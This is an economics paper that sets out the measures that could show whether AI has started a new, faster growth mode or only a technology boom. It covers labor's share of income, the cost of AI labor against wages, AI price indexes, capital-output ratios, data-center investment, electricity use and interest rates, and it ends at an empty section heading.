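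As of July 2026, the network-adjusted capital share in electronics was flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century. This is some evidence that the national decline in labor's share does not come from the automation of machine production.

The measure has three weaknesses. High profit margins on chips would raise it even if the number of workers stayed the same. Many electronic parts come from abroad, and American statistics do not record how foreign suppliers divide their income between workers and owners. The industry with the highest share may also be one that earns mostly rent from land or minerals, where a rise would be weak evidence of automation.

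### How steep and how broad a fall would have to be

Labor's share would have to fall much faster than it has in the past to be evidence of a new growth mode. It fell about 7 points in roughly the ten years after 2000, without modern AI, so a similar decline in the 2030s would be ambiguous. A fall of ten points in five years would be almost three times as fast.

The share formula shows what such a fall would require. When capital and labor each receive about half of income, as they do now, labor's share falls each year by approximately

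¼ × (σ − 1)/σ × growth of effective capital per worker

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, effective capital per worker would have to grow by about 17 percent a year for labor's share to fall by two percentage points a year. If the elasticity is 1.25 and effective capital per worker grows by 10 percent a year, labor's share never falls by more than about half a point a year. A steep fall would therefore be strong evidence for a new growth mode, but the lack of one would not rule out a new mode with slower growth. Firms could also cause a steep fall by giving many tasks to machines at once, which would raise a, capital's weight in the production function.

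Quarterly data could reveal a steep fall in the labor share fairly quickly, because the share is much less noisy than growth. Its quarterly changes since early 2024, calculated from the revised BLS indexes, have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. If these changes are independent and revisions add an error of half a point, the standard error of the total change after *n* quarters is √(0.09*n* + 0.25). The table shows how long the decline would take to exceed the old pace of 0.4 points a year by two standard errors.

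| New pace of decline | Time to detect | Total fall by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 19 quarters (nearly 5 years) | 4.8 points |
| 1.5 points a year | 7 quarters | 2.6 points |
| 2 points a year | 4 quarters | 2 points |

As with growth, these times give only an even chance of detection and leave out the publication lag. Ten quarterly changes are also a small sample, and a recession or a burst of inflation would cause larger swings. More importantly, a two-point fall in one year would show only that the decline had sped up. A second year would help rule out inflation, but the fall would have to continue at that pace for four or five years to exceed what a boom could plausibly cause.

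The range of industries in which labor's share falls could help distinguish a new growth mode from a technology boom sooner. If industries that produce 5 percent of business output automated all their jobs, and their labor share had been average, the overall share would fall by less than three points. A boom confined to software and a few kinds of office work could cause a fall of that size. For a ten-point fall, industries producing nearly a fifth of output would have to automate all their jobs, or a much larger group would have to automate some. In a new growth mode, the decline should therefore spread to physical work such as manufacturing, construction and care, and it should appear whether labor's share is measured before or after depreciation.

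Manufacturing shows no such change so far. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, BLS found that hours worked in factories rose by 0.9 percent and output per hour by only 0.4 percent. Labor cost per unit of output rose by 4.0 percent, faster than in nonfarm business as a whole.

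## The cost of AI labor compared with wages

Firms hand work to AI when that costs less than paying people to do it, so the cost of AI labor should change before labor's share of income does. Advertised prices are a poor guide to this cost because they cover an attempt at a task, not a finished piece of work.

### The cost of a finished task

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. The effective cost of AI labor for one task is

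cost = (price per token × tokens per attempt + checking per attempt) ÷ success rate + fixed cost ÷ number of tasks

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. If half of attempts are good enough, a firm needs an average of two attempts to finish a task. The fixed cost covers connecting the AI to the firm's data, changing procedures and training staff.

In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from professional work, experts spent an average of 109 minutes assessing each piece of AI work, at a cost of $86 in wages. Benefits add about 30 percent to American wages, according to *AlphaEval* (2026), so one check costs about $112. At the same hourly rate, a report that takes a professional six hours to write would cost about $369.

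*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) calculates that leading AI models cost about $21 per million tokens in March 2026. Suppose that each attempt at a report uses a million tokens and succeeds half the time, and that a firm spends $100,000 on integration, which lasts for 2,000 reports.

| Part | Calculation | Cost per finished report |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $21 × 2 attempts | $42 |
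| Human checking | $112 × 2 attempts | $224 |
| Fixed cost | $100,000 ÷ 2,000 | $50 |
| **AI total** | | **$316** |
| **Professional** | 6 hours | **$369** |

Checking makes up about 70 percent of the total cost of using the AI. If token prices fell by 90 percent, the total would drop by only 12 percent, to $278. Raising the success rate from 50 to 90 percent would cut the total to $198. At a success rate of 40 percent, the AI would cost $382, more than the professional would.

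The token use, success rate and fixed cost are assumptions, and 109 minutes may be more than a busy manager would spend. People's work often needs review too, which *GDPval* leaves out. If the professional's report needed the same check, it would cost $481, and AI would compare much more favorably.

Checking is also human labor, so its cost rises with wages however cheap computing becomes. Even if the AI were free and always right, a firm that still spent 109 minutes checking each report could produce only 3.3 times as many reports per hour of human work. People would remain the scarce input, as in a technology boom. A new growth mode requires AI that firms can use with very little checking.

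### What finishing real tasks costs

The computing cost of AI labor is already far below wages. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two AI agents, programs that carry out work in several steps, cost $0.94 and $2.39. Those figures exclude the cost of human checking, and the agents' work was not yet good enough for the saving to be real.

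Success rates have since risen. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested agents on 690 office tasks. The best agent of 2024 completed 43 percent, and the best of 2026 completed 97.7 percent. A cheaper 2026 model beat the 2024 record at about one-hundredth of the cost, a roughly tenfold fall per year. But the best agent still fails about one task in forty, and a firm that can't tell which tasks failed has to check them all.

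*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost 13 cents per successful attempt, but its total cost divided by the number of tasks it completed all 20 times was $6.80. Most of the gap arises because each of those tasks took 20 attempts, which works out to 34 cents per attempt. The rest comes from GPT-5.4's unreliability. The two figures imply that only about 39 percent of its successes were on tasks it never failed.

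For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the costs were 48 cents and $13.30, and the same calculation gives 71 percent. The more expensive model may well cost less overall, since its extra 34 cents per success pays for about 20 seconds of the professional's time in the example above.

An AI agent can be far cheaper than a person up to some level of quality but unable to exceed that level at any price. A note by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes each person and each AI agent by a curve showing the score reached at each level of spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the research group tested six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for employees, so the effective cost of AI labor at that standard is still undefined.

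Harder tasks also use more tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* explains that new training methods let models do harder tasks largely by making longer outputs useful, and that these tasks often need more steps. A firm's AI bill per task can therefore rise because it is giving AI bigger jobs, even as the price of any given level of performance falls.

Fixed costs are the least known part of the cost of AI labor. The Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) calls them hard to quantify because nobody observes them directly. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that in computer vision, the cost of running the AI is small compared with the other costs of automating a task. This is true even if a worker is assumed to make one decision per second, which deliberately overstates the computing needed to replace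 them.

### How fast AI prices are falling

Estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices run from 7 percent to more than 90 percent, mainly because they hold different things constant.

The lowest estimate of the fall in AI prices, 7 percent a year, comes from the matched-model method, which follows the price of each model from month to month. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculated it from prices posted between January 2025 and July 2026. AI companies seldom change the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and the method misses that improvement.

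Zhu's preferred method, a hedonic index, first estimates how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, then removes that premium:

change in index = change in average price − β × change in average capability

Here β is the increase in the logarithm of price for each additional unit of capability. Average posted prices rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but the models on sale became more capable, a gain worth 0.58 a year. The index therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent.

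This result depends on the capability scores. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older and newer models, and six of them showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Dropping those six leaves the ranking of models almost unchanged but slows the estimated fall in prices to around 30 percent a year, because it changes the measured capability gaps between models.

Bontadini and colleagues tracked 21 model releases by leading AI companies from March 2023 to March 2026. In a preliminary draft, they estimate that the price per token fell by 24.5 percent a year, though the data are also compatible with no fall. Dividing each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's capability index raises the estimated annual decline to 38.5 percent.

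The second figure is doubtful. The paper's description of the index implies that scores rose by about a third over the three years. That would reduce a $21 token to about $16 in 2023 terms, rather than the $8 that Bontadini and colleagues report. The yearly fall would then be a little over 30 percent. The zero point of the capability index is also arbitrary, so there is no reason to think that a model with a third more points is worth a third more.

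Prices fall faster where buyers can switch easily. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can change models by editing one line of code. The quality-adjusted price of models there fell by about 70 percent a year, through the arrival of new models rather than price cuts on old ones.

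The steepest estimates of the decline in AI prices come from tracking the cheapest model that can reach a fixed benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that this price falls by a factor of five to ten each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) put the factor at thirteen. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

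| Source | What the measure follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Each model's own price | 2025 to mid-2026 | 7% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, unadjusted | Token prices of leading models | 2023 to early 2026 | 24.5% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted | Same, divided by a capability score | 2023 to early 2026 | 38.5% |
| Zhu, hedonic | All models, at constant capability | 2025 to mid-2026 | 40% |
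| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price on one marketplace | 2024 to 2026 | About 70% |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cheapest model at a fixed score | To 2025 | 80–90% |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest model at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 92% |

A firm whose task never changes, and which always switches to the cheapest adequate model, would see its AI costs fall roughly as shown in the bottom rows. But Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and the decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when models first reach a given score to less than fivefold a year two years later.

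Simple averages cannot replace these measures. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median posted price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, while Bontadini and colleagues find that the price of leading models only halved. Most of the difference is probably due to the many small, cheap models that entered the market in that time.

None of these measures is a price for finished work. Zhu tried to build one by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it uses per task, but could not tell whether the result was rising or falling. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so the series could not reflect changes over time in how many tokens models use per task.

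The decline may also have paused. Half of the total fall in Zhu's hedonic index came in February and September 2025, when several cheap and capable models entered the data. The index rose slightly from January to July 2026, although the data are consistent with a moderate fall. Soto and colleagues report that chips have kept getting cheaper per unit of computing power but that memory has become a constraint. They suggest watching Korean export prices, since two Korean companies make about 70 percent of the world's main type of memory chip. A memory shortage could explain the pause, but Zhu doesn't test this, and seven months is a short time in a series that moves in steps.

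Posted prices also differ from suppliers' costs and from what large customers pay. Investors may be subsidizing prices below cost, and large customers negotiate private discounts. If such subsidies ended, AI labor would become more expensive without any change in the technology.

### Why cheaper AI fits both views

Falling costs alone do not distinguish a new growth mode from a technology boom, since computing became at least a trillion times cheaper between 1940 and 2014 while overall growth stayed ordinary. Nordhaus's chart fits a fall in cost of about 35 percent a year, which means a dollar bought about 53 percent more computing each year. He reports a 53 percent yearly fall in cost, which is too steep for the chart.

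AI would differ if it cost less than human workers for a steadily wider range of work, until that range included nearly all work, even physical work. The task evidence above covers only work done on a computer, so it can't show whether AI is approaching that point.

Income data suggest that the range is still narrow. Bontadini and colleagues find that the share of American business income going to software, including research on software and AI, rose sharply from 2017. Much of the rise was in the industries that produce software. In other industries, the share going to digital capital, which includes computers, rose only modestly up to 2024. Counting firms' payments for cloud services makes the rise outside the software industries look larger, but those payments include a lot of ordinary computing.

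Total spending on AI is another test of how readily AI replaces labor. If the price of AI halves relative to wages and firms adjust fully, spending on AI relative to total wages doubles if the elasticity of substitution is two, but falls by 29 percent if it is one half. Spending that kept rising as AI got cheaper would suggest that AI was replacing labor readily. Computers did not show this pattern after the 1990s, when their share of business income shrank.

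So far, spending on AI has risen even as its price has fallen. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week by October 2026. Zhang and colleagues calculate that revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year on sale, while quality-adjusted prices fell by 70 percent. Suppliers are also spending more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though some of that money pays for training new models.

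This is weak evidence for a new growth mode, because spending on a new technology rises in its early years at almost any elasticity, as firms that spent nothing on it begin to buy. OpenRouter's customers also respond unusually quickly to price, and the marketplace has grown faster than the largest AI developers. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that global revenue from AI software and services was about $72 billion in 2025, less than 0.1 percent of world output. It would be stronger evidence if firms that already use AI throughout their business kept spending more on it, relative to their wage bill, each time it got cheaper.

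### AI in official price indexes and GDP

American statistical agencies have no separate price index that adjusts AI services for capability. Zhu reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the matched-model method for software in the consumer price index, without a hedonic adjustment. Researchers at the bureau did exploratory work on hedonic models for cloud computing in 2023. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's price index for software combines matched models with estimates based on production costs.

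The choice of price index greatly affects measured quantities. Suppose spending on AI doubles in a year while prices fall by 40 percent. Firms then buy 3.3 times as much AI as before. With a matched-model index that falls by 7 percent, the official figure would be 2.2 times.

Most of this error does not affect GDP, because GDP counts only final products. Suppose an accounting firm sells $1,000 of audits to households and buys $50 of AI services to produce them. The AI is an intermediate input, like electricity or paper. The accounting firm adds $950 of value and the AI company adds $50, so GDP rises by $1,000, the value of the audits.

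If statisticians underestimate how much AI an accounting firm bought, they understate the AI company's output and the accounting firm's inputs by the same amount. The errors cancel in GDP, although they distort measured productivity in each industry. Errors in measuring AI sold directly to consumers, government or foreign buyers do not cancel.

AI used by firms therefore adds to GDP only when it leads to more or better final products. If the accounting firm did the same audits with fewer people, GDP would stay the same until the people it no longer needed produced something else or the firm sold more audits. Even a real gain might not show up in GDP because, as Soto and colleagues point out, statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If AI let the firm cut its fees by a fifth for the same audits, and the official price index did not reflect the cut, measured output would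 fall by a fifth.

Under accounting rules, a firm's measured labor share also depends on whether it rents or owns its AI. Suppose a firm with $1,000 of output and no purchased inputs pays $600 in wages, then replaces $100 of wages with $50 of rented AI. The rent counts as a purchased input, so value added falls to $950. With wages now at $500, the labor share falls from 60 to 52.6 percent. If the firm owned the AI instead, value added would stay at $1,000 and the share would fall to 50 percent. The rental income appears as profit in the AI industry, so official figures make AI's effects look more concentrated there than they are.

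International accounting standards revised in 2025 treat some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware, and software licenses of a year or more, as investment by the user, which counts toward GDP. Firms usually pay for AI per use, and the standards still treat those purchases as intermediate inputs. Bontadini and colleagues argue that this treatment misses real investment, for example when a firm pays for cloud computing to build a customized model that it will use for years.

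### Detection in market prices and in official data

AI companies post prices on the day they release a model, so new prices are visible immediately, but a change in the trend takes much longer to establish. With 18 months of data, Zhu's estimate of the rate of decline, 0.51 a year, has a standard error of about 0.2. If the rate doubled, the change would still be slightly less than two standard errors after another 18 months of data.

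Directly measuring the range of tasks that AI does for less than people could be quicker. Suppose researchers sampled 200 tasks from across the economy each year, including physical ones, and compared the effective cost of AI labor with wages. If AI were cheaper on 30 percent of tasks one year and 40 percent the next, the rise would be about two standard errors, so a change that fast would be detectable within about a year.

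Official statistics would take longer than trials like these to show a change. If AI became cheaper than people for most office work in January 2027, the trials could show it by early 2028. BEA's update in the fall of 2028 would probably be the first to include annual survey data for 2027, and it would group AI purchases with other software and cloud services because the national accounts have no line for AI spending. A matched-model price index might miss the change entirely.

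Productivity figures would show the effect later still, since firms would first have to reorganize around the cheaper labor.

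## The capital-output ratio and the make-up of investment

Before AI can do any work, firms have to buy chips, build data centers and connect them to a power supply. This spending raises the capital-output ratio for a while, but economists disagree about which way the ratio would move in a new growth mode. Nordhaus expects it to rise faster and faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left it out of its indicators because the direction is ambiguous. The ratio could rise while firms build capital ahead of output, then fall once growth comes mainly from accumulating capital and each unit produces more.

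### Why fast growth implies a low ratio

If an economy invests a fraction s of its output Y, and a fraction δ of its capital K wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ. When the ratio is steady, capital and output both grow at the same rate g. Setting sY/K − δ equal to g and rearranging gives

K/Y = s / (g + δ)

An economy that grows by 20 percent a year has to add 20 percent to its capital stock every year and replace the 5 percent that wears out, so its annual investment must equal a quarter of the stock. If it invests only a fifth of its output, the stock can be worth no more than 0.8 years of output.

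| Growth rate | Ratio when 20% of output is invested | Ratio when 40% of output is invested |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 3.5% | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A higher investment rate can offset the fall in the capital-output ratio, but only within limits. To keep the ratio at 2.9 while growing by 20 percent a year, an economy would have to invest 71 percent of its output.

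### Two ways of counting capital

Much of the disagreement comes from how Nordhaus counts capital. He uses efficiency units, in which a computer that does twice the work counts as two computers. Official statistics approximate this by adjusting price indexes for quality:

quality-adjusted ratio = (value of capital ÷ value of output) ÷ (price of capital ÷ price of output)

Suppose computers are worth 3 percent of a year's output both now and in ten years, but their quality-adjusted price halves relative to other prices over that time. The ratio of computers to output stays at 3 percent at current prices but doubles when adjusted for quality.

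In Nordhaus's model, the capital-output ratio rises by one measure and falls by the other. The table uses the same settings as the earlier check on his projections, with machines improving by 10 percent a year (compounded continuously), an elasticity of 1.25 and an investment rate of 20 percent.

| Year | Output growth | Ratio with machines counted at cost | Quality-adjusted ratio (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
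| 0 | 5% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 20 | 8% | 1.7 | 6 |
| 40 | 15% | 1.2 | 32 |
| 48 | 20% | 0.9 | 56 |

By the time growth reaches 20 percent, the capital-output ratio has fallen by more than half when capital is measured at cost, but risen 56-fold when it is adjusted for quality. Nordhaus and the Stanford lab can therefore both be right. However, growth in the quality-adjusted ratio slows from 10 percent a year at the start to about 7 percent a year at the end, so with these settings Nordhaus's model does not produce the acceleration that his test requires.

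The quality-adjusted capital-output ratio could fall along with the ratio at current prices, because price indexes miss some improvements. If better AI models let a chip bought in 2026 do twice as much work in 2028, statisticians still count one chip, so output per chip rises. The ratio at current prices is safer to watch, since rapid growth arithmetically lowers it unless the investment rate rises a great deal.

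The current-price and quality-adjusted ratios have also stopped diverging in the usual direction. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that prices of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades before the AI boom, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. When computers get more expensive, the current-price ratio rises faster than the quality-adjusted one.

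### A boom raises the ratio too

Suppose two economies each start with a capital-output ratio of 2.86 and growth of 2 percent. Both raise investment from 20 to 22.5 percent of output for five years to build data centers, then return it to 20 percent. In the boom economy, growth rises to 3 percent for ten years and then returns to 2 percent. In the economy with a new growth mode, growth rises by one percentage point every year from year six.

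| Year | Boom: growth | Boom: ratio | Accelerating path: growth | Accelerating path: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.86 | 2% | 2.86 |
| 5 | 2% | 2.96 | 2% | 2.96 |
| 10 | 3% | 2.81 | 7% | 2.57 |
| 15 | 3% | 2.71 | 12% | 1.91 |
| 20 | 2% | 2.75 | 17% | 1.34 |

The capital-output ratio rises identically during the buildout in a technology boom and in a new growth mode, so a rise now would not distinguish them. The ratio then falls in both, because a boom also makes output grow faster than capital for a time. By Nordhaus's quality-adjusted measure, the American ratio fell by 1.2 percent a year in the 1990s. Only a much steeper or deeper fall would point to a new growth mode. At an investment rate of 20 percent, even permanent growth of 3.5 percent would not take the ratio below about 2.4.

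By year ten, when the two ratios clearly differ, one economy is growing by 7 percent a year and the other by 3 percent. The ratio is therefore more useful for confirming a takeoff than for detecting one early.

### Chips that wear out quickly

A change in what firms buy can lower the capital-output ratio without a change in growth. AI chips lose their value in a few years, while office buildings last for decades. If a shift toward chips raised average depreciation from 5 to 7 percent a year, the steady-state ratio at 2 percent growth would drop from 2.9 to 2.2. An economist who overlooked the shift could mistake the drop for the start of a takeoff.

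Short asset lives also widen the gap between gross output, which is what GDP measures, and net output, which subtracts depreciation. Suppose a country's GDP grows by 2 percent a year, and it always spends 2.5 percent of GDP on equipment that loses a fifth of its value annually. The stock of equipment levels off at about 11 percent of GDP, and about nine-tenths of the spending then only replaces what has worn out. GDP includes all of that spending, but net output includes only the remaining tenth. If the same money went into buildings that lose 2.5 percent of their value a year, a little over half would go to replacement.

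In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) expect data centers to raise net income much less than gross income over the long run for this reason. They are less worried about whether the chips will pay for themselves. A rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and power equipment. In October 2025, cloud companies advertised such racks for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and running one costs about $0.2 million. At full use, a rack would pay for itself in roughly a year.

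Those figures imply that a data center has a capital-output ratio of only about 0.5 to 0.7, lower than the 0.8 of an economy growing by 20 percent a year. But the low ratio probably reflects scarce chips more than a new kind of production. Advertised prices also leave out discounts, idle time and some overheads. If competition cut the rent to $2 million, the rack would add $1.8 million a year to gross output. With a five-year life, depreciation would equal half of that, and the capital-output ratio would be 2.5.

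### How AI investment enters GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians count all investment and then subtract imports. If an American company buys a $100 server made in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $100 and GDP does not change, but the server still adds to the American capital stock. A buildout that relies on imported equipment adds as much capital as one that uses domestic equipment but less output, so it raises the capital-output ratio more.

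Subtracting technology imports greatly reduces AI's contribution to American growth. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software added more than a percentage point to annualized GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting those imports. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 points in the third. They put the net contribution at around 20 percent of GDP growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15 percent. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters.

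Measuring growth by industry gives technology a larger role. The value added by computer manufacturing, data processing and computer services contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. This method includes services sold by existing data centers as well as new investment. It also includes much ordinary computing, so it probably overstates AI's contribution.

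Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI spending goes from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year and all the equipment is domestic, it adds about a point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 2 percent, it adds almost nothing more to growth. A lasting effect has to come from what the equipment produces. Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of computing and AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment itself, assuming that data centers stay full, prices hold up and most of the services go to final users.

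### The buildout in 2026

By late 2026, spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). That is already more than during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Furman estimates that spending was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and that imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of the increase. He ran the extra spending through the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found that it had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

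The result depends on the import share, which Furman assumes to be 75 percent, and on the Fed raising interest rates in response to the extra demand. It also excludes any productivity gains from using the equipment, so it measures the effect of building data centers rather than the effect of AI.

The boom is concentrated in information-processing equipment. In the first official estimate for the third quarter, investment in this equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for software, 7.5 percent for research and development and 12.7 percent for business investment as a whole (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Business investment grew at its fastest rate since 2020 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

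Information-processing equipment accounted for 72 percent of the increase in equipment spending between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to a calculation in *Said equipment investment hit a record, growing 16.6% a year*, Inside the Suits' fact check of the Treasury secretary. Total equipment investment had not grown so fast over the first three quarters of a year since 2010, during the recovery from a deep recession.

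Imports offset nearly all of this in GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that the second estimate raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, with effects on growth of about equal size. The comparison leaves out data-center construction, which is mostly domestic, but Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) found that including it through 2025 would not have changed the overall picture. The two revisions may share a cause, since BEA says it based the rise in equipment investment mainly on import data.

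Headlines about imports can mislead in the other direction. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US growth. This subtraction mostly cancels what the same equipment added to investment, so it does not mean that the buildout slowed the economy. The analysts also link the surge in imports to a tariff due on December 4, which gave companies a reason to buy early. Some of the third quarter's investment may therefore have been moved forward from later quarters.

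Other kinds of investment are shrinking. Furman reports that private investment apart from data centers and their equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction spending on factories fell 22 percent after adjusting for costs, and spending on offices and warehouses fell 13 percent each. Baker argues that the AI boom is taking construction workers away from other projects, though high interest rates would have a similar effect.

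Subtracting this decline from the extra AI spending leaves total private investment up by roughly 0.6 percent of GDP. That would raise a capital-output ratio of three by only about 0.2 percent a year. So far, the buildout has changed the makeup of the capital stock much more than its size.

### Information capital's share

Information capital's share of the capital stock should eventually distinguish the two views, because it levels off in a boom and keeps rising in a new growth mode. The Stanford lab reports that information-processing equipment has recently returned to its early-2000s share of business equipment. The share was last this high around the peak of the dot-com boom, and no new growth mode followed. It would have to rise well past that peak and stay there to show a clear break.

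The historical trend in information-processing equipment's share of capital also depends on which capital is counted. Nordhaus was surprised that this equipment fell as a share of all private capital, including houses, between 1990 and 2012. But his figures show that equipment of every kind was shrinking relative to buildings and intellectual property. Information-processing equipment made up about 24 percent of business equipment in both years.

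The shares of software and research in capital have risen more steadily. Between 1990 and 2012, software rose from 0.7 to 1.6 percent of private capital, and research and development from 2.8 to 3.6 percent. The Stanford lab finds that their combined share of business capital is still rising, with no sign of slowing. Since this trend began decades before modern AI, its continuation does little to show whether a new growth mode has begun.

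Chips and computers depreciate so quickly that their share of the capital stock stays low even during a huge buildout. In an economy that grows 2 percent a year and has a capital stock worth three years of output, equipment that loses a fifth of its value each year would make up half of that stock only if annual spending on it were 33 percent of GDP. The United States spends about 2.5 percent of GDP on data centers and their contents. A share near half would therefore be very strong evidence of a new growth mode, but the share could stay far below that for years after one began.

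Higher prices, such as those caused by a chip shortage, can also raise the share without any new machines, because these figures value the whole stock at current prices. If information equipment is 4 percent of all capital and its price rises by 13 percent while other prices stay the same, its share rises to 4.5 percent, which could be mistaken for a small step toward a new growth mode.

### Electricity

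Electricity use is a good check because it does not depend on price indexes or assumptions about depreciation. The Stanford lab finds that electricity generation has recently grown slightly faster than its historical average, while total energy consumption has grown at an ordinary rate. Furman reports that construction spending on power, including oil and gas, rose by 6 percent over the past year while most other construction fell, and he thinks some of this spending is probably for data centers.

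American electricity generation grew by about 7 percent a year in the 1960s, a little over 2 percent a year in the 1990s, and hardly at all between the mid-2000s and 2020. It did not surge during the computer boom around 2000. A return to 2 percent growth would therefore stand out against recent years but would have been ordinary in the 1990s. If data centers used 5 percent of the country's electricity and their use grew by 20 percent a year, they would add one percentage point to annual growth in electricity use, which is well within what a technology boom could produce.

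In a new growth mode, machines would also do physical work throughout the economy, so electricity use should rise widely, not just in data centers. If it grew faster than the 7 percent a year of the 1960s for several years, a boom in computing alone would be hard to accept as the explanation. Slower growth in electricity use would be weaker evidence against a new growth mode, because chips keep getting more efficient and power plants and grid connections take years to build.

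### When capital data appear

BEA calculates the capital stock by adding up past investment and subtracting estimated depreciation. It publishes the results once a year, usually in the fall, for the end of the previous year. If a change began in January 2027, the first capital-stock figures to include it would come out in the fall of 2028. Investment figures come out every quarter with GDP, so economists can follow the buildout much sooner than they can measure the stock.

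Revisions to a single year's investment hardly affect the ratio, because the capital stock contains decades of purchases. If investment is a fifth of GDP and the stock is worth three years of GDP, raising one year's investment by 5 percent raises the stock by only a third of a percent. Revisions to GDP can matter more. BEA's 2024 update raised growth for 2022 and 2023 by a combined percentage point, which by itself would lower the ratio by about 1 percent, as large a change as the current buildout would produce in five years.

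Assumptions about depreciation matter most. Raising the assumed rate from 5 to 6 percent a year would lower the steady ratio at 2 percent growth from 2.9 to 2.5. The rate is particularly uncertain for AI chips, the most important capital here, because nobody has yet seen how a full generation of them ages under heavy use.

The effect of a real takeoff would eventually exceed these errors. On the accelerating path above, the capital-output ratio falls by 2.9 percent in year eight, more than twice the pace of the 1990s. But that figure would come out in the fall of year nine, when GDP releases would already have shown growth of 5 percent or more for over a year.

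## What interest rates and investment plans imply about expected growth

Capital-stock figures show a buildout a year or more after it happens. Interest rates and companies' spending plans could move much sooner because both depend on what people expect. If investors decided in 2027 that growth would reach 10 percent in the 2030s, bond prices would change within days, while GDP growth might look ordinary for years. But investors and managers can be wrong, and interest rates respond to much besides growth.

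### Why faster growth raises interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Someone who saves a dollar gives up a dollar of spending today and gets 1 + *r* dollars next year, where *r* is the real rate. Next year's dollar is worth less to them for two reasons. They are impatient, at a rate ρ, and if their spending grows by *g* they will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less. They are willing to save only if the interest makes up for both:

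1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ, or approximately r = ρ + θg

The number θ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If θ is one, doubling someone's spending halves the value of another dollar to them. If impatience is 1 percent and θ is one, 2 percent growth implies a real interest rate of about 3 percent, and 10 percent growth implies about 11 percent. If θ is two, the rates are about 5 and 21 percent.

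Borrowers push the rate in the same direction. The return on an extra machine is roughly

return = capital's share of income ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation

If capital earns a third of income, the ratio of capital to annual output is three, and depreciation is 5 percent a year, the net return on capital is about 6 percent. If better technology lets the same machines produce 50 percent more, the ratio falls to two and the return rises to about 12 percent. Firms then compete to borrow, and they can start as soon as they expect the improvement.

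Uncertainty works against both effects, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In a common version of the formula, uncertainty lowers the real rate by ½θ² times the variance of growth. If θ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 3 percent adds two percentage points to the rate. If the standard deviation of growth also rises from 2 to 10 percentage points, the added uncertainty cancels nearly all of that increase.

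### Evidence from ordinary growth

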